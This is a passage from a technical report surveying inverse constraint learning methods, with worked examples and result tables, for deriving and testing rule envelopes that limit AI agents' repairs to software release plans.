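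The usual model is a constrained Markov decision process. It has states, actions, probabilities for the state that follows each action, a reward r and a cost c for each action in each state, and a limit ε. The best policy maximizes the expected total reward while keeping the expected total cost at or below ε. The limit applies to the average, so some runs may exceed it. A reviewer who forbids migrating without a backup wants that rule to hold in every run, so an envelope needs the strict version, in which costs are never negative and ε is 0. The learner knows the reward and has to infer the cost.

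Scobee and Sastry introduced the statistical approach in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They assume that a demonstrator chooses a permitted trajectory τ with probability

P(τ | C) = exp(β r(τ)) / Z(C),

where C is the set of constraints, r(τ) is the trajectory's total reward, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(β r) over all permitted trajectories. Forbidden trajectories have probability zero. The number β measures how strongly the demonstrator prefers better trajectories. The learner looks for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable.

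For the hospital, let the reward be minus the cost and let β = 1. The nurse's first trip along route 2 then has these probabilities:

| Forbidden cells | Probability of route 2 |
|---|---|
| none | 12% |
| d | 12% |
| a1 or a2 | 95% |
| a1 or a2, and d | 100% |

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Malik, Anwar and colleagues, describes Scobee and Sastry's search as greedy. It starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that most raises the probability of the demonstrations. Here a1 and a2 tie for the first addition. Adding d then raises the probability from 95% to 100%, so a learner that only maximizes the probability will forbid d too. In general, forbidding something nobody demonstrated never lowers the probability, so the learner needs a preference for few constraints or a stopping rule. That choice determines whether the robot may use d.

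More demonstrations make this worse. Suppose the nurse takes route 2 a hundred times. Under the model, she would take route 3 on about 5% of trips if d were permitted, so a hundred trips without route 3 are about 129 times as probable if d is forbidden. If she is twice as sensitive to cost (β = 2), the same hundred trips are only 1.3 times as probable. So a statistical learner can draw conclusions about costlier routes, but they depend on a guess about how often a sensible person would take a bad route for no reason.

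*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to actions with uncertain outcomes and infers how much risk the demonstrator accepts. This matters for agents because their tool calls often fail. An engineer who makes two backups may be following a rule, or she may do it because she knows that one backup in twenty is corrupt.

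Checking one constraint at a time becomes too slow when there are many states. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* replaces the list of candidates with a neural network φ that gives each action in each state a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). Training alternates between two steps:

1. Train a policy to collect as much reward as possible while avoiding whatever the network currently scores as forbidden.
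2. Adjust the network so that the demonstrations become more probable compared with the policy's own trajectories.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a related version in which the network is a classifier trained to distinguish the states the policy visits from those the expert visits.

In the hospital, the first policy takes route 1, because nothing is forbidden yet. The nurse didn't take that route on her first trip, so the network lowers the scores of both a1 and a2. The next policy takes route 2, which matches her trip, and training stops. The network now forbids both a1 and a2, so a1 is a false block if only a2 is off limits. No policy needed to visit d, so the network gives d a score without having been trained on it.

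### Counterfactuals instead of unsafe data

In the training loop, the policy has to try forbidden actions before the network learns to forbid them. This is acceptable in a simulator but not on a live database. Some methods avoid the problem by training on stored data, but that data must include unsafe behaviour that someone else has already produced.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, published this month, learn a constraint from safe demonstrations alone. They combine two sources of evidence. The first is the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe what has to be true at the best point that a constraint allows. Leaving out the terms for the robot's movement, they are

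∇r = λ∇c, c ≤ 0, λ ≥ 0 and λc = 0.

Here c is positive where the constraint is broken, ∇ gives the direction and rate of steepest increase, and λ measures how strongly the constraint holds the expert back. In one test task, a simulated four-legged robot earns more reward the faster it walks, but its speed must not exceed 0.5. An expert that walks at exactly 0.5 could earn more by speeding up, so ∇r isn't zero. The first condition then requires λ to be positive, and the last requires c to be zero, so 0.5 must be the limit.

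The second source is inference from higher-reward alternatives that the expert did not take. The method first uses the demonstrations to learn a model of how the robot moves. It then takes 24-step stretches of a demonstration, generates 64 altered versions of each in the model, and estimates how much reward would follow the last step. If an altered version earns more in total than the expert did, the method treats it as a violation. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is correct if the expert is optimal and both the model and the estimate of future reward are exact. If such a version broke no constraint, the expert could have switched to it, continued optimally, and earned more than the supposedly optimal demonstration did.

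The two sources fail in opposite ways. The next table covers five simulated robots, tested on a separate set of movements, some of which break the constraint. It shows the share of these movements that the true constraint and each learned constraint permit. The last column gives the probability that the combined method assigns a higher danger score to a randomly chosen forbidden movement than to a randomly chosen permitted one. Guessing would score 0.5.

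| Robot and limit | True | KKT only | Alternatives only | Both | Ranking (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ant, speed | 77% | 99% | 0% | 68% | 0.831 |
| ant, joint speeds | 63% | 89% | 0% | 53% | 0.616 |
| hopper, foot angle | 45% | 59% | 0% | 24% | 0.602 |
| half-cheetah, position | 51% | 39% | 0% | 36% | 0.993 |
| walker, speed | 26% | 69% | 0% | 20% | 0.705 |

The constraint learned from the KKT conditions alone is too permissive on four of the five tasks, because it is based only on what the expert did. The constraint learned from the alternatives alone rejects everything. Combining the two brings the share of admitted movements closer to the true share on most tasks, but the resulting constraint is always somewhat too strict overall, and on two tasks it ranks movements only a little better than chance. Poor ranking matters because an envelope can admit roughly the right number of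 movements and still be inadequate if many of them are the wrong ones.

This weakness seems to arise when the network generalizes from the alternatives labeled as violations to movements unlike them, which an envelope would have to do for repairs. The labeling step isn't the cause, because when Zhang and colleagues checked the selected alternatives against the true constraint, at least 92% contained a real violation on every task.

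The results still clearly improve on earlier work. Zhang and colleagues trained policies under each learned constraint and counted violations in runs of 1,000 steps. The largest improvement over ICSDICE, whose constraint learner also uses possibly unsafe data, was on the ant's speed limit, where violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8. The smallest was on the half-cheetah, where they fell from 83.0 to 54.3. However, the policies were also trained on the possibly unsafe data, after the learned constraint had filtered out movements it classified as forbidden. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the whole process can work without such data.

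In four simulated mazes, the average overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, was 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE. Every method had to mark as forbidden the 15% of the map it scored as most dangerous, so this comparison measures how well a method locates forbidden areas but not how well it estimates their total size. When a planner used the learned maps, the robot spent 4–9% of its time steps in forbidden areas, compared with 14–21% under ICSDICE. Even with the true map, it spent up to 6% there because it cut across corners.

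A single demonstration can be enough if someone gives the learner a template, meaning the kind of constraint to look for. With one unknown number to find, such as the size of an obstacle, the method returned 64 for a true value of 64 on a simulated quadcopter and −2.98 for a true value of −3 on the half-cheetah. On the ant, which had to stay above −3, it returned −2.05, which would cause false blocks between those two positions. ICSDICE returned −3.99 for the ant, which would cause false permissions between −3.99 and −3. A template helps here as much as it did for temporal rules, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate number.

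Software plans pose a further difficulty because the KKT conditions need a reward and a constraint that change smoothly, while these plans consist of discrete steps such as "back up" and "deploy". The other half of the method, the inference from alternatives, doesn't need smoothness and would carry over, but it rejected everything when used alone.

### Learning to act safely without a stated constraint

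Another approach is to learn safe behaviour directly. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) object that methods such as *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* judge a trajectory by multiplying the scores of its steps. A single unfamiliar step can therefore give the whole trajectory a low score, which makes the agent too cautious. A step with a middling score and a high reward can also lead the agent to act unsafely.

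The SafeQIL algorithm trains a network to estimate how likely a given state is to have come from the demonstrations, but it never produces a constraint. The agent earns the task's reward in familiar states and mostly receives a penalty in unfamiliar ones. The algorithm also uses the value of a matched state in the demonstrations to limit the value that the agent can expect from an action in an unfamiliar state. This gives the agent a reason to return to familiar states after leaving them.

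Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated robot tasks, using 40 demonstrations per task that people recorded with a keyboard. The table compares SafeQIL with an agent that ignores safety and with VICRL, an inverse constrained method that learns a probability distribution over constraints. Lower safety costs and higher rewards are better. The human demonstrators had a safety cost of zero on every task.

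| Task | Cost, ignoring safety | Cost, VICRL | Cost, SafeQIL | Reward, VICRL | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach a goal | 49.2 | 63.0 | 34.2 | 21.9 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| circle inside a boundary | 392.2 | 5.5 | 29.3 | 26.3 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| press buttons | 299.3 | 34.7 | 70.1 | −14.1 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| push an object | 245.4 | 55.8 | 57.2 | −9.1 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

On all four tasks, SafeQIL had a lower safety cost than the agent that ignored safety. It also beat the method of Malik and colleagues on all four, in both settings tested. But its cost never came close to the demonstrators' cost of zero, and its reward was negative on the last two tasks. Its cost on the button task varied widely between the three training runs, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 73. VICRL learned the boundary in the second task well, but on the first task it was less safe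 than an agent that ignored safety.

None of the methods matched the demonstrators' safety, even on the demonstrated tasks, after learning from forty demonstrations that contained no violations. SafeQIL is a poor source for an approval envelope because it gives the reviewer nothing to read or approve. It also trains by acting in the environment, where it can break the constraints it is meant to respect. Finally, it treats unfamiliar states as probably unsafe, but a good repair will often pass through states that no demonstrator visited.

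### Choosing how cautious to be

An inferred constraint would be easier to use if we knew how likely it was to be too loose. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets the user choose a confidence level λ and aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with probability λ.

In this method, φ is the share of people who would call a trajectory safe if many were asked. A neural network compares the trajectory with every demonstration and produces two totals, which act like counts of evidence for and against the trajectory's safety. These totals define a beta distribution over φ. Other methods use the average of such a distribution, but this one uses a lower value, which φ exceeds with probability λ.

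For example, suppose the comparison yields the equivalent of eight observations in favour and none against. The mean of the distribution is 0.9, but at 90% confidence the method uses 0.77. With 80 observations in favour, it uses 0.97. The constraint starts strict and loosens as demonstrations accumulate, as an envelope should. A user who finds the policy too restricted can collect more demonstrations or accept a lower confidence.

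With the confidence level λ set to 70%, the share of runs with a violation fell below 30% in four of five simulated robot tasks. The exception was a pendulum task on which every method struggled. In a test with a walking robot at 80% confidence, violations eventually fell below 20% with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. Raising λ from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward.

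These violation rates don't measure the same thing as the confidence level, although Subramanian and colleagues treat them as confirmation of it. A constraint could be certain to be slightly too loose and lead to few violations, or be strict enough 70% of the time and lead to disaster in the other 30%. The confidence level also depends on the network that scores how similar two trajectories are. All the network's examples of expert behaviour are safe, so if it wrongly scores a dangerous repair as similar to them, further demonstrations will increase confidence in the mistake. The confidence level might help a team decide when to collect more demonstrations, but it would be rash to let an agent run a novel repair because of it.

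### If the demonstrator wanted something else

All these methods attribute a demonstrator's choices to a known goal and an unknown constraint, so a mistake about the goal leads to a mistake about the constraint. Suppose the nurse avoids route 1 because it passes a noisy building site, which raises its cost to her from 4 to 7. The learner, which counts only distance, will infer that a1 or a2 is forbidden, causing a false block. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the learner puts the cost of route 1 at 7 when it is really 4, it will infer that she had no reason to go that way and miss a real prohibition.

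Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters by replacing the true reward with a neural network's approximation. Violations rose on all five robot tasks, by factors between 1.9 and 5.8. On the ant task with limited joint speeds, they rose from 15.3 to 89.4 per run. Training the approximation to match the true reward's slopes as well as its values reduced this to 67.0, but that requires knowing the true reward's slopes, which makes an approximation largely unnecessary.

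Engineers rarely write down what they are minimizing during a release, which might be time, the number of commands, the risk of being woken at night, or some mixture that changes with the deadline. Before inferring constraints from what an engineer avoided, a team could ask her to rate a few alternatives on these criteria, but it may be simpler to ask her whether those alternatives are allowed.

A demonstrator may also have the right goal but take a route that isn't the best. Chou and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a demonstration's cost exceeds that of the best permitted trajectory by at most a fraction δ. The learner can then infer only that trajectories with a cost below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ are forbidden. With a margin of 50%, the nurse's trip along route 2 is evidence only against routes with a cost below 6/1.5 = 4. Route 1 has a cost of exactly 4, so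 the learner can't conclude anything about it. In a test with people steering a simulated car, they instead treated trajectories with a cost up to 10% lower than the demonstration's as only probably unsafe. This keeps more of the evidence, but the learned map had the largest error of all their experiments.

An expert may take a roundabout route because the tools allow nothing better. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies people who know how to do a task but control a robot through an interface that forces slow, segmented movements. Similarly, an engineer whose release tool runs one command at a time will never back up two databases at once, and a learner that knows only her goal will conclude that parallel backups are forbidden. The record of a demonstration should include what the demonstrator was able to do, so that the learner doesn't mistake a limitation of the tool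 for a rule.

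## Applying learned constraints to a new goal or a changed system

A demonstration shows how one person pursued one goal with one set of tools, and a repair can change all three. If the new version of the software is faulty, the agent's goal changes from deploying it to restoring the old one. If the usual backup server is down, the agent may have to use a slower one, which changes the dynamics, meaning what each action does and how long it takes. The agent that carries out the repair is also usually not the engineer who gave the demonstrations.

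| What changes | Example | A learned constraint stays valid if |
|---|---|---|
| goal | bring back the old version | it contains nothing the engineer did only for the old goal, and the old goal would have tempted her to break every rule that matters now |
| dynamics | a slower backup server | it describes the harm itself, or the new system can recover from every situation the old one could |
| agent | a program instead of an engineer | it applies to whoever acts, and doesn't depend on what the engineer would have done next |

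### The point of no return

A learner may infer a different constraint from the one the demonstrator had in mind, even if the demonstrations are perfect. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that, under ideal conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the backward reachable tube rather than the failure set. The failure set contains the states in which something has already gone wrong, such as a car touching a tree. The tube also contains every state from which the car can no longer be guaranteed to avoid the tree, for example because it is too close and moving too fast to stop.

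The first step of the proof shows that demonstrations can't distinguish the two sets, because an expert avoiding the trees would behave the same way as one avoiding the tube. An expert who always avoids the trees never enters the tube, because from there she might be unable to avoid the trees. An expert who avoids the tube also avoids the trees, because the tube contains them.

The second step shows which set the learner returns. The learner compares the expert with a policy that has no constraints and gives each state s the score

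c(s) = log(ρ₀(s) / ρ_E(s)),

where ρ₀(s) and ρ_E(s) measure how often the unconstrained policy and the expert visit s. Both are assumed to act with enough randomness that the unconstrained policy sometimes visits every state and the expert sometimes visits every state outside the tube. Inside the tube ρ_E(s) is zero, so the score is infinite and the learner forbids the state. Outside the tube the score is finite.

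Real experts don't visit every safe state, so a learner will also forbid some safe states. Qadri and colleagues reduce this problem by pooling demonstrations of many tasks. They tested this on a simulated car driving around a circular obstacle while a disturbance pushed it off course. One version of the car could turn and change speed about twice as sharply as the other. With about 200 demonstrations for each version, the learned constraints resembled the separately computed tubes, and the less agile car had the larger tube. The agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues think this is why the difference between tube and obstacle had gone unnoticed, since most earlier experiments used agile systems.

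If the system stays the same, the tube is more useful than the failure set, because a checker that keeps the agent out of the tube also keeps it out of situations it can't recover from. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses a learned constraint this way to train a filter that changes a controller's actions only as much as safety requires. In four simulated systems, the filter performed about as well as one trained with the true safety labels. Applying the learned constraint to a different system causes problems.

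### A car with weaker brakes

A car braking at rate a from speed v needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. From 10 m/s, it needs 10 m if it brakes at 5 m/s² and 20 m if it brakes at 2.5 m/s².

Suppose experts demonstrate driving towards a wall in the first car. The learner infers that the distance to the wall must always be at least v²/10 metres, which is 10 m at 10 m/s. Someone then applies this rule to the second car, which is 15 m from the wall and travelling at 10 m/s. The rule permits this state, but the car will hit the wall even if it brakes as hard as it can from now on:

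| Distance to the wall | Speed | Distance the rule requires | Does the car satisfy the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 10.0 m/s | 10.0 m | yes |
| 10 m | 8.7 m/s | 7.5 m | yes |
| 5 m | 7.1 m/s | 5.0 m | only just |
| 2 m | 5.9 m/s | 3.5 m | no |
| 0 m | 5.0 m/s | 2.5 m | no, it hits the wall |

The car first breaks the rule just under 5 m from the wall, when it still needs 10 m to stop. The 10 m rule is a false permission for the second car.

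A checker can avoid this error by simulating the whole journey with the second car's brakes and rejecting any plan that breaks the rule at any point. It will then reject every plan that starts at 15 m. The latest point at which it lets the car start braking from 10 m/s is 20 m from the wall, which is the correct limit. The same rule is therefore safe when the checker tests whole plans with the correct dynamics, but not when it tests one state at a time.

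Qadri and colleagues analyse only the case in which a planner plans whole trajectories under the new dynamics. They conclude that a constraint learned from a fully agile system doesn't make a less agile system too cautious, but that a constraint learned from a moderately agile system does make a clumsy system too cautious. The second conclusion doesn't seem to follow. A clumsy car that can stay safe indefinitely never enters its own tube, which contains the nimbler car's tube, so the constraint learned from the nimbler car doesn't restrict it any further. The braking example is consistent with this, since the planner there needs only 20 m.

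Transferring a rule in the other direction, from the car with weak brakes to the car with strong brakes, does cause false blocks. At 10 m/s, the rule keeps the car with strong brakes 20 m away, although 10 m would be enough.

A release can have a point of no return too. Suppose the database has to be available by 8 a.m. A migration takes 30 minutes, and restoring the old database after a failure takes another 30. The engineer therefore never starts a migration after 7 a.m., and the learner learns this as a rule. A year later the database has grown and each step takes an hour. An agent that retries a migration at 6:30 satisfies the rule, but if the migration fails at 7:30, the database won't be back until 8:30.

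Checking the whole plan helps here only if the checker has the new durations and accounts for possible failure. These conditions are hard to meet during a repair, because the agent is often responding to a system that has stopped behaving as expected.

Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations on several systems, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids. The result should be closer to the true failure set. With the two cars, however, this keeps the 10 m rule and drops the 20 m one, so it is safe only for a checker that tests whole plans. They also suggest learning constraints on features that don't depend on the dynamics. "The database is available at 8 a.m." remains correct however long a migration takes, and so does "the car can stop before the wall" if the checker knows the car's current stopping distance. A reviewer could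 probably supply rules like these more easily than a learner could find them, since they are the reasons for the behaviour.

### When the old goal leaks into the constraint

A learner that is wrong about the demonstrator's goal may treat part of that goal as a constraint, an error called reward leakage. This happened in the example of the nurse who avoided the noisy building site.

Suppose a robot carries a tray to the right in every demonstration. The learner may infer a weak constraint against moving left. This mistake is harmless while the goal is on the right, but it wrongly blocks the robot when it has to fetch something from the left. The learner can also make the opposite mistake and treat keeping the tray level as part of the old goal. The restriction then disappears when the goal changes, and the robot is wrongly allowed to tilt the tray.

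Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, try to separate the two. Their method, transferable constraint learning, works as follows:

1. Use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, to find a total reward r that explains the demonstrations.
2. Ask the user which features the goal can depend on, such as the positions of the tray and its destination.
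3. Split r into a task reward that uses only those features and a remainder. Choose the task reward so that a robot pursuing it alone would behave as much like the demonstrator as possible.
4. Treat the remainder as the constraint. For a new goal, combine it with a new task reward, and set the limit at the largest penalty that occurs in any demonstration, so that every demonstrated step stays permitted.

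The third step uses the goal to explain as much of the demonstrated behavior as possible, so less of that behavior is mistakenly attributed to the constraint. Jang and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments, with 32 demonstrations in each.

| Task | Constraint to learn | What was new in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| carry an object on a tray | tilt it by at most 15° | object, start and destination |
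| follow a wall | stay 0.10–0.15 units away | shape of the wall |
| wipe a surface | press with a force of at least 0.8 | shape of the surface |

Transferable constraint learning had the lowest violation rate of the six methods in all the new environments. In tests on 6,000 variations of the tray task, it reached the destination without a violation in up to 89.1% of cases. With unfamiliar objects, its success rate was up to 72% higher than the next best method's, which was the inverse constrained reinforcement learning of Malik and colleagues. That method and two others had done about equally well on the familiar object with familiar destinations.

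Jang and colleagues also measured the leakage directly in 100 randomly generated reaching tasks. The constraint their method learned had almost no correlation with the true task reward, while the other methods' constraints were strongly correlated with it. On a real robot arm, a constraint learned from 16 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object also worked for a T-shaped object.

These results are encouraging for repairs that change the destination or the object. But the simulated demonstrations came from policies trained on the true constraint, so they were cleaner than a person's would be. The method also depends on the user's list of features. Anything the demonstrator wanted that isn't on the list becomes part of the constraint. A real rule about a listed feature, such as an area the tray must not enter, could be learned as part of the task reward and lost when the goal changes.

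### Demonstrations of several tasks

Another way to limit leakage is to collect demonstrations with different goals. A preference that comes from one goal will usually be missing from the others, whereas a real constraint applies to all of them. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, learn a single constraint from K tasks that have different known rewards but the same dynamics. As in the single-task method, the learner alternates between training policies, now one for each task, and adjusting the constraint. It chooses the constraint c that maximizes

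(1/K) Σₖ [J(πₖ, c) − J(πₖᴱ, c)],

where J(πₖ, c) is the total cost under c of the learner's policy for task k, and J(πₖᴱ, c) is that of the expert. The sum rises if c penalizes something that only the learner's policies do, and falls if c penalizes something that any of the experts does. If an engineer never restores a database during a release but does so after a failed migration, including both tasks gives the learner evidence against a general ban on restoring.

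Demonstrating several tasks doesn't help when the dynamics change. With more tasks, the learner gets closer to the tube of the system that all the tasks share, which is still the wrong set for another system. Qadri and colleagues used the multi-task algorithm in their car experiment, and their proof also covers the multi-task case. Training a policy for every task in each round takes a lot of computation, so they stopped at about 200 tasks.

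Kim and colleagues' method requires the reward for each task to be known. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement. As Qadri and colleagues summarize it, the method describes each demonstration by its average feature values, and on a new task it allows only policies whose feature values are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones (that is, lie in their convex hull).

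The method works if the unknown constraint limits a weighted sum of the features, w · f ≤ ε. If two demonstrations with features f₁ and f₂ both satisfy this limit, so does every weighted average of f₁ and f₂, whatever w and ε are. The demonstrators have to be safe but not efficient. Nobody has to know what they wanted, so no estimated reward can end up as part of the constraint.

The convex hull works well for quantities such as speeds and forces but poorly for release plans. Suppose the two features are whether a run makes a backup and whether it migrates the database, recorded as 1 or 0. One demonstration does both, (1, 1), and another does neither, (0, 0). A policy that chooses at random, with equal probability, between making a backup without migrating and migrating without a backup has average features of (0.5, 0.5). That point lies in the hull, although half the policy's runs break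 the reviewer's rule. Testing each plan separately would prevent this, but with yes-or-no features, a single plan lies in the hull only if some demonstration had exactly the same features, so the method would allow very few new repairs.

### A constraint or a corrected reward

Instead of learning a constraint, inverse reward correction learns a term to add to the known reward so that the demonstrated behaviour receives the highest total reward. This is a simpler problem, but *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction can stop working in a new environment.

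In their example, an agent can take an unsafe route with a reward of 2 or a safe one with a reward of 1, and the expert takes the safe one. A correction of −1.1 on the unsafe route is enough to explain this. The rewards then change slightly:

| Situation | Unsafe route | Safe route | Route the agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| original reward | 2.0 | 1.0 | unsafe |
| original reward with correction | 2 − 1.1 = 0.9 | 1.0 | safe |
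| new reward with the same correction | 2.1 − 1.1 = 1.0 | 0.9 | unsafe |

The correction is a penalty, so the agent will still take the unsafe route if the reward for doing so becomes large enough. A hard constraint forbids the unsafe state whatever the rewards are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar case for treating safety explicitly when the reward is the unknown part and has to transfer to new tasks.

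Yue and colleagues prove that a transferred hard constraint prevents an action if, in both the old environment and the new one, the action would have earned more than the expert's choice and so must have been forbidden. The guarantee doesn't cover a repair that deletes old backups when a disk is full, because an ordinary release gave no reason to delete them. It also doesn't cover the car with weak brakes at 15 m, because that state was safe for the first car.

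The guarantee also fails for soft constraints, which limit the average cost instead of forbidding an action. Suppose the limit is 0.8 and entering a certain cell has a true cost of 1. (These numbers omit a discount factor that applies equally to all the costs.) A learner might infer a cost of 0.85, which explains why the expert avoids the cell. In the new environment, the same route leads into the cell only 90% of the time. The inferred average cost is then 0.765, so the agent may take the route, but the true average cost is 0.9, which is above the limit.

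Yue and colleagues compared the two approaches in four small grid worlds where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding forbidden cells. They made new versions of the grids by raising the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15, and the chance of a random move from 5% to 10%. Agents with corrected rewards learned faster in the original grids but entered forbidden cells in the new ones. Agents with transferred constraints learned to avoid those cells completely and eventually earned as much reward as the expert.

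In a test with a soft constraint where only the reward changed, the correction stayed safe up to a reward of 1.4 and failed from 1.6 upwards, while the constraint stayed safe up to 2, the highest value tested. Tests on a simulated two-legged robot gave similar results after a 10% increase in reward and some added sensor noise. All these tests raised the reward, the change under which a fixed penalty performs worst, so they show that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

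Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) view the simpler approach more favourably in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Methods such as that of Malik and colleagues learn a cost function and a separate multiplier λ that sets how heavily the cost counts against the reward. Hugessen and colleagues prove that the multiplier is unnecessary if the learner can scale the cost function by any positive number, because doubling λ has the same effect as doubling the cost. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can then solve the problem.

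Hugessen and colleagues tested their method on five simulated robots, mostly with limits on where they could go. The basic version had fewer violations than an established constraint learner on most summary measures, and an improved version also earned more reward before the first violation. Results varied widely between runs, and the two approaches used different training algorithms, so the researchers don't claim that their method is always better.

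The two papers are more compatible than they seem. Yue and colleagues add the learned term to the new reward unchanged, while Hugessen and colleagues argue that it should serve as a constraint in the new task, with a new multiplier. In the two-route example, a multiplier of 1.1 would be enough, since 2.1 − 1.1 × 1.1 = 0.89, which is less than 0.9. A team can therefore learn with the simpler method as long as it doesn't reuse the result as a fixed penalty. However, Hugessen and colleagues measured performance only on the tasks they had trained on, so their claim that nothing is lost in transfer rests on the mathematical equivalence.

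The limits on an agent's plan repairs need to be stated as constraints rather than penalties. A reviewer can judge the rule "never enter this cell" on its own, but to judge a penalty of 1.1, the reviewer must also know the rewards it is weighed against, and those may change with the next repair.

### A different agent

A hard rule about events, such as "a backup comes before any migration", can usually be given to another agent safely if the goal and the tools stay the same, because the rule doesn't depend on who performs the steps. The exceptions are when the engineer had permission to do things that the agent isn't allowed to do, or when the agent has tools that she lacked, since her demonstrations contain no evidence about how it may use those tools.

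Another problem is that an action can be safe only because of what the demonstrator would have done afterwards. In their analysis of soft constraints, Yue and colleagues measure an action's cost as its immediate cost plus the expected cost of everything that follows, which depends on the policy the agent follows from then on. Even when the dynamics are unchanged, their proof that a soft constraint transfers safely assumes that the policies that were best in the old environment are still best in the new one.

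Suppose 5% of migrations fail, and the reviewer will accept at most a 1% risk of a long outage. The engineer watches each migration and restores the database in 99 of 100 failures, so her risk of a long outage is 0.05%. Her demonstrations support the rule "migrating after a backup is allowed". An agent can follow this rule on the same migration, but if it recovers from only half of the failures, its risk is 2.5%, which is more than the reviewer will accept.

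The rule transfers safely only if it requires the behaviour that made the demonstrations safe, such as checking the migration and restoring the backup if it fails. A learner can find such a requirement only if some demonstrations contain failures, because when every migration succeeds, the record doesn't show that the engineer was ready to step in.

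## Testing learned rules on repairs no one has reviewed

Every method of learning rules depends on conditions that a team can't confirm from its own records. Elimination, for instance, produces no false permissions if the candidates include all the reviewer's rules and every approval was correct, but a record of approved plans can look the same whether or not these conditions hold. The team can instead test the learned rules on new repairs and compare the results with a reviewer's decisions. How much the team learns from this comparison depends mainly on where the new repairs come from.

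### Why a random hold-out is too easy

The standard test in machine learning is to learn from a random part of the data and count the errors on the rest. Suppose a team has 1,000 approved plans, of which 990 are successful releases such as BMTDN and TDN. The other ten are BMN, in which the migration failed and the agent stopped and told the owners. The team sets aside 200 plans at random. About two of them will be BMN, and the learner will train on the other eight, more than enough to eliminate the coincidental rules "T before N" and "D before N". The envelope admits all 200 plans, so the team finds no errors.

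If the team sets aside all ten BMN plans instead, the learner keeps both coincidences and the envelope blocks all ten. The random split measured only how the envelope treats kinds of failure already in the record, and the next repair may respond to a new kind.

Kekatos, Bruto da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Mine Locally, Verify Globally*, held out whole groups of data when they tested rules mined from network traffic at 21 receivers on four continents. A typical rule is that a packet of one kind comes no more than four seconds after a packet of another kind. The researchers decided which rules needed such a time window using data from six receivers, then tested those decisions on six others. Separately, they made the decisions using one half of the recording period and tested them on the other half. Decisions based on several receivers held in both tests, but decisions based on a single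 receiver did not. At one receiver, the measured benefit of a window changed by up to 28.3 percentage points between the two halves. A random sample of packets from the whole period would have mixed the halves and hidden this change.

The same study shows how a careless test can make a rule look better than it is. Every receiver's clock started at zero. When Kekatos and colleagues put all the recordings on one time axis, one rule seemed to hold in 91.6% of cases, but it held in only 11.6% when they checked each recording separately. On the merged axis, a packet on one continent could satisfy the rule for a packet on another. The same error could occur with logs of agents that work in parallel, because one run's backup may appear to satisfy "B before M" for another run's migration.

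### Generating repairs and judging them blind

Held-out approvals can only reveal false blocks. To find false permissions, a team needs repairs that the envelope admits and nobody has judged yet, and the agent's own planner can supply them:

1. Sort the recorded failures into types, such as a failed migration, an unreachable backup server or a full disk. Set some types aside with all their plans, and learn the envelope from the rest.
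2. Cause each set-aside failure in a copy of the system. Let the planner search for a repair inside the envelope, with the same goals, tools and costs as in real use, and keep the repair it would run.
3. Let the planner search again without the envelope, and keep a random sample of the repairs that the envelope would have blocked.
4. Mix the two groups and have reviewers judge every repair without knowing which group it came from. Show them the time of day, the state of the system and anything else that could matter.
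5. For each type of failure, report the share of admitted repairs that the reviewers reject and the share of blocked repairs that they accept.

Reviewers should not be told whether the envelope has passed a repair, because they may trust the envelope instead of reading the plan. Language models that stand in for reviewers may have a similar weakness. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines formal specifications that models wrote for correct and faulty programs. When a specification wrongly accepted a faulty program, it was usually because the program had misled the model, not just because the specification was too weak. This explained 81.8% of such errors with GPT-5.5.

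Judging repairs carefully takes time. In *How Good Are the Specs?* (Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues, 2016), two reviewers independently inspected most of the rule violations found in Java programs. They then met to settle their disagreements, and a third reviewer confirmed every apparent bug. Each of the first two spent 4 to 54 minutes on each violation. At that pace, two reviewers would need a total of 40 to 540 hours to judge 300 repairs. Release plans are probably quicker to judge than strangers' code, but a team should still budget for days of work.

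After a successful test, the team may want to relearn the envelope with the set-aside failures included. If the team uses elimination, the extra approvals can only widen the envelope, so the new version may contain false permissions that the tested one didn't. The team should either keep the tested envelope or test the new one on fresh failures.

### Why one score is not enough

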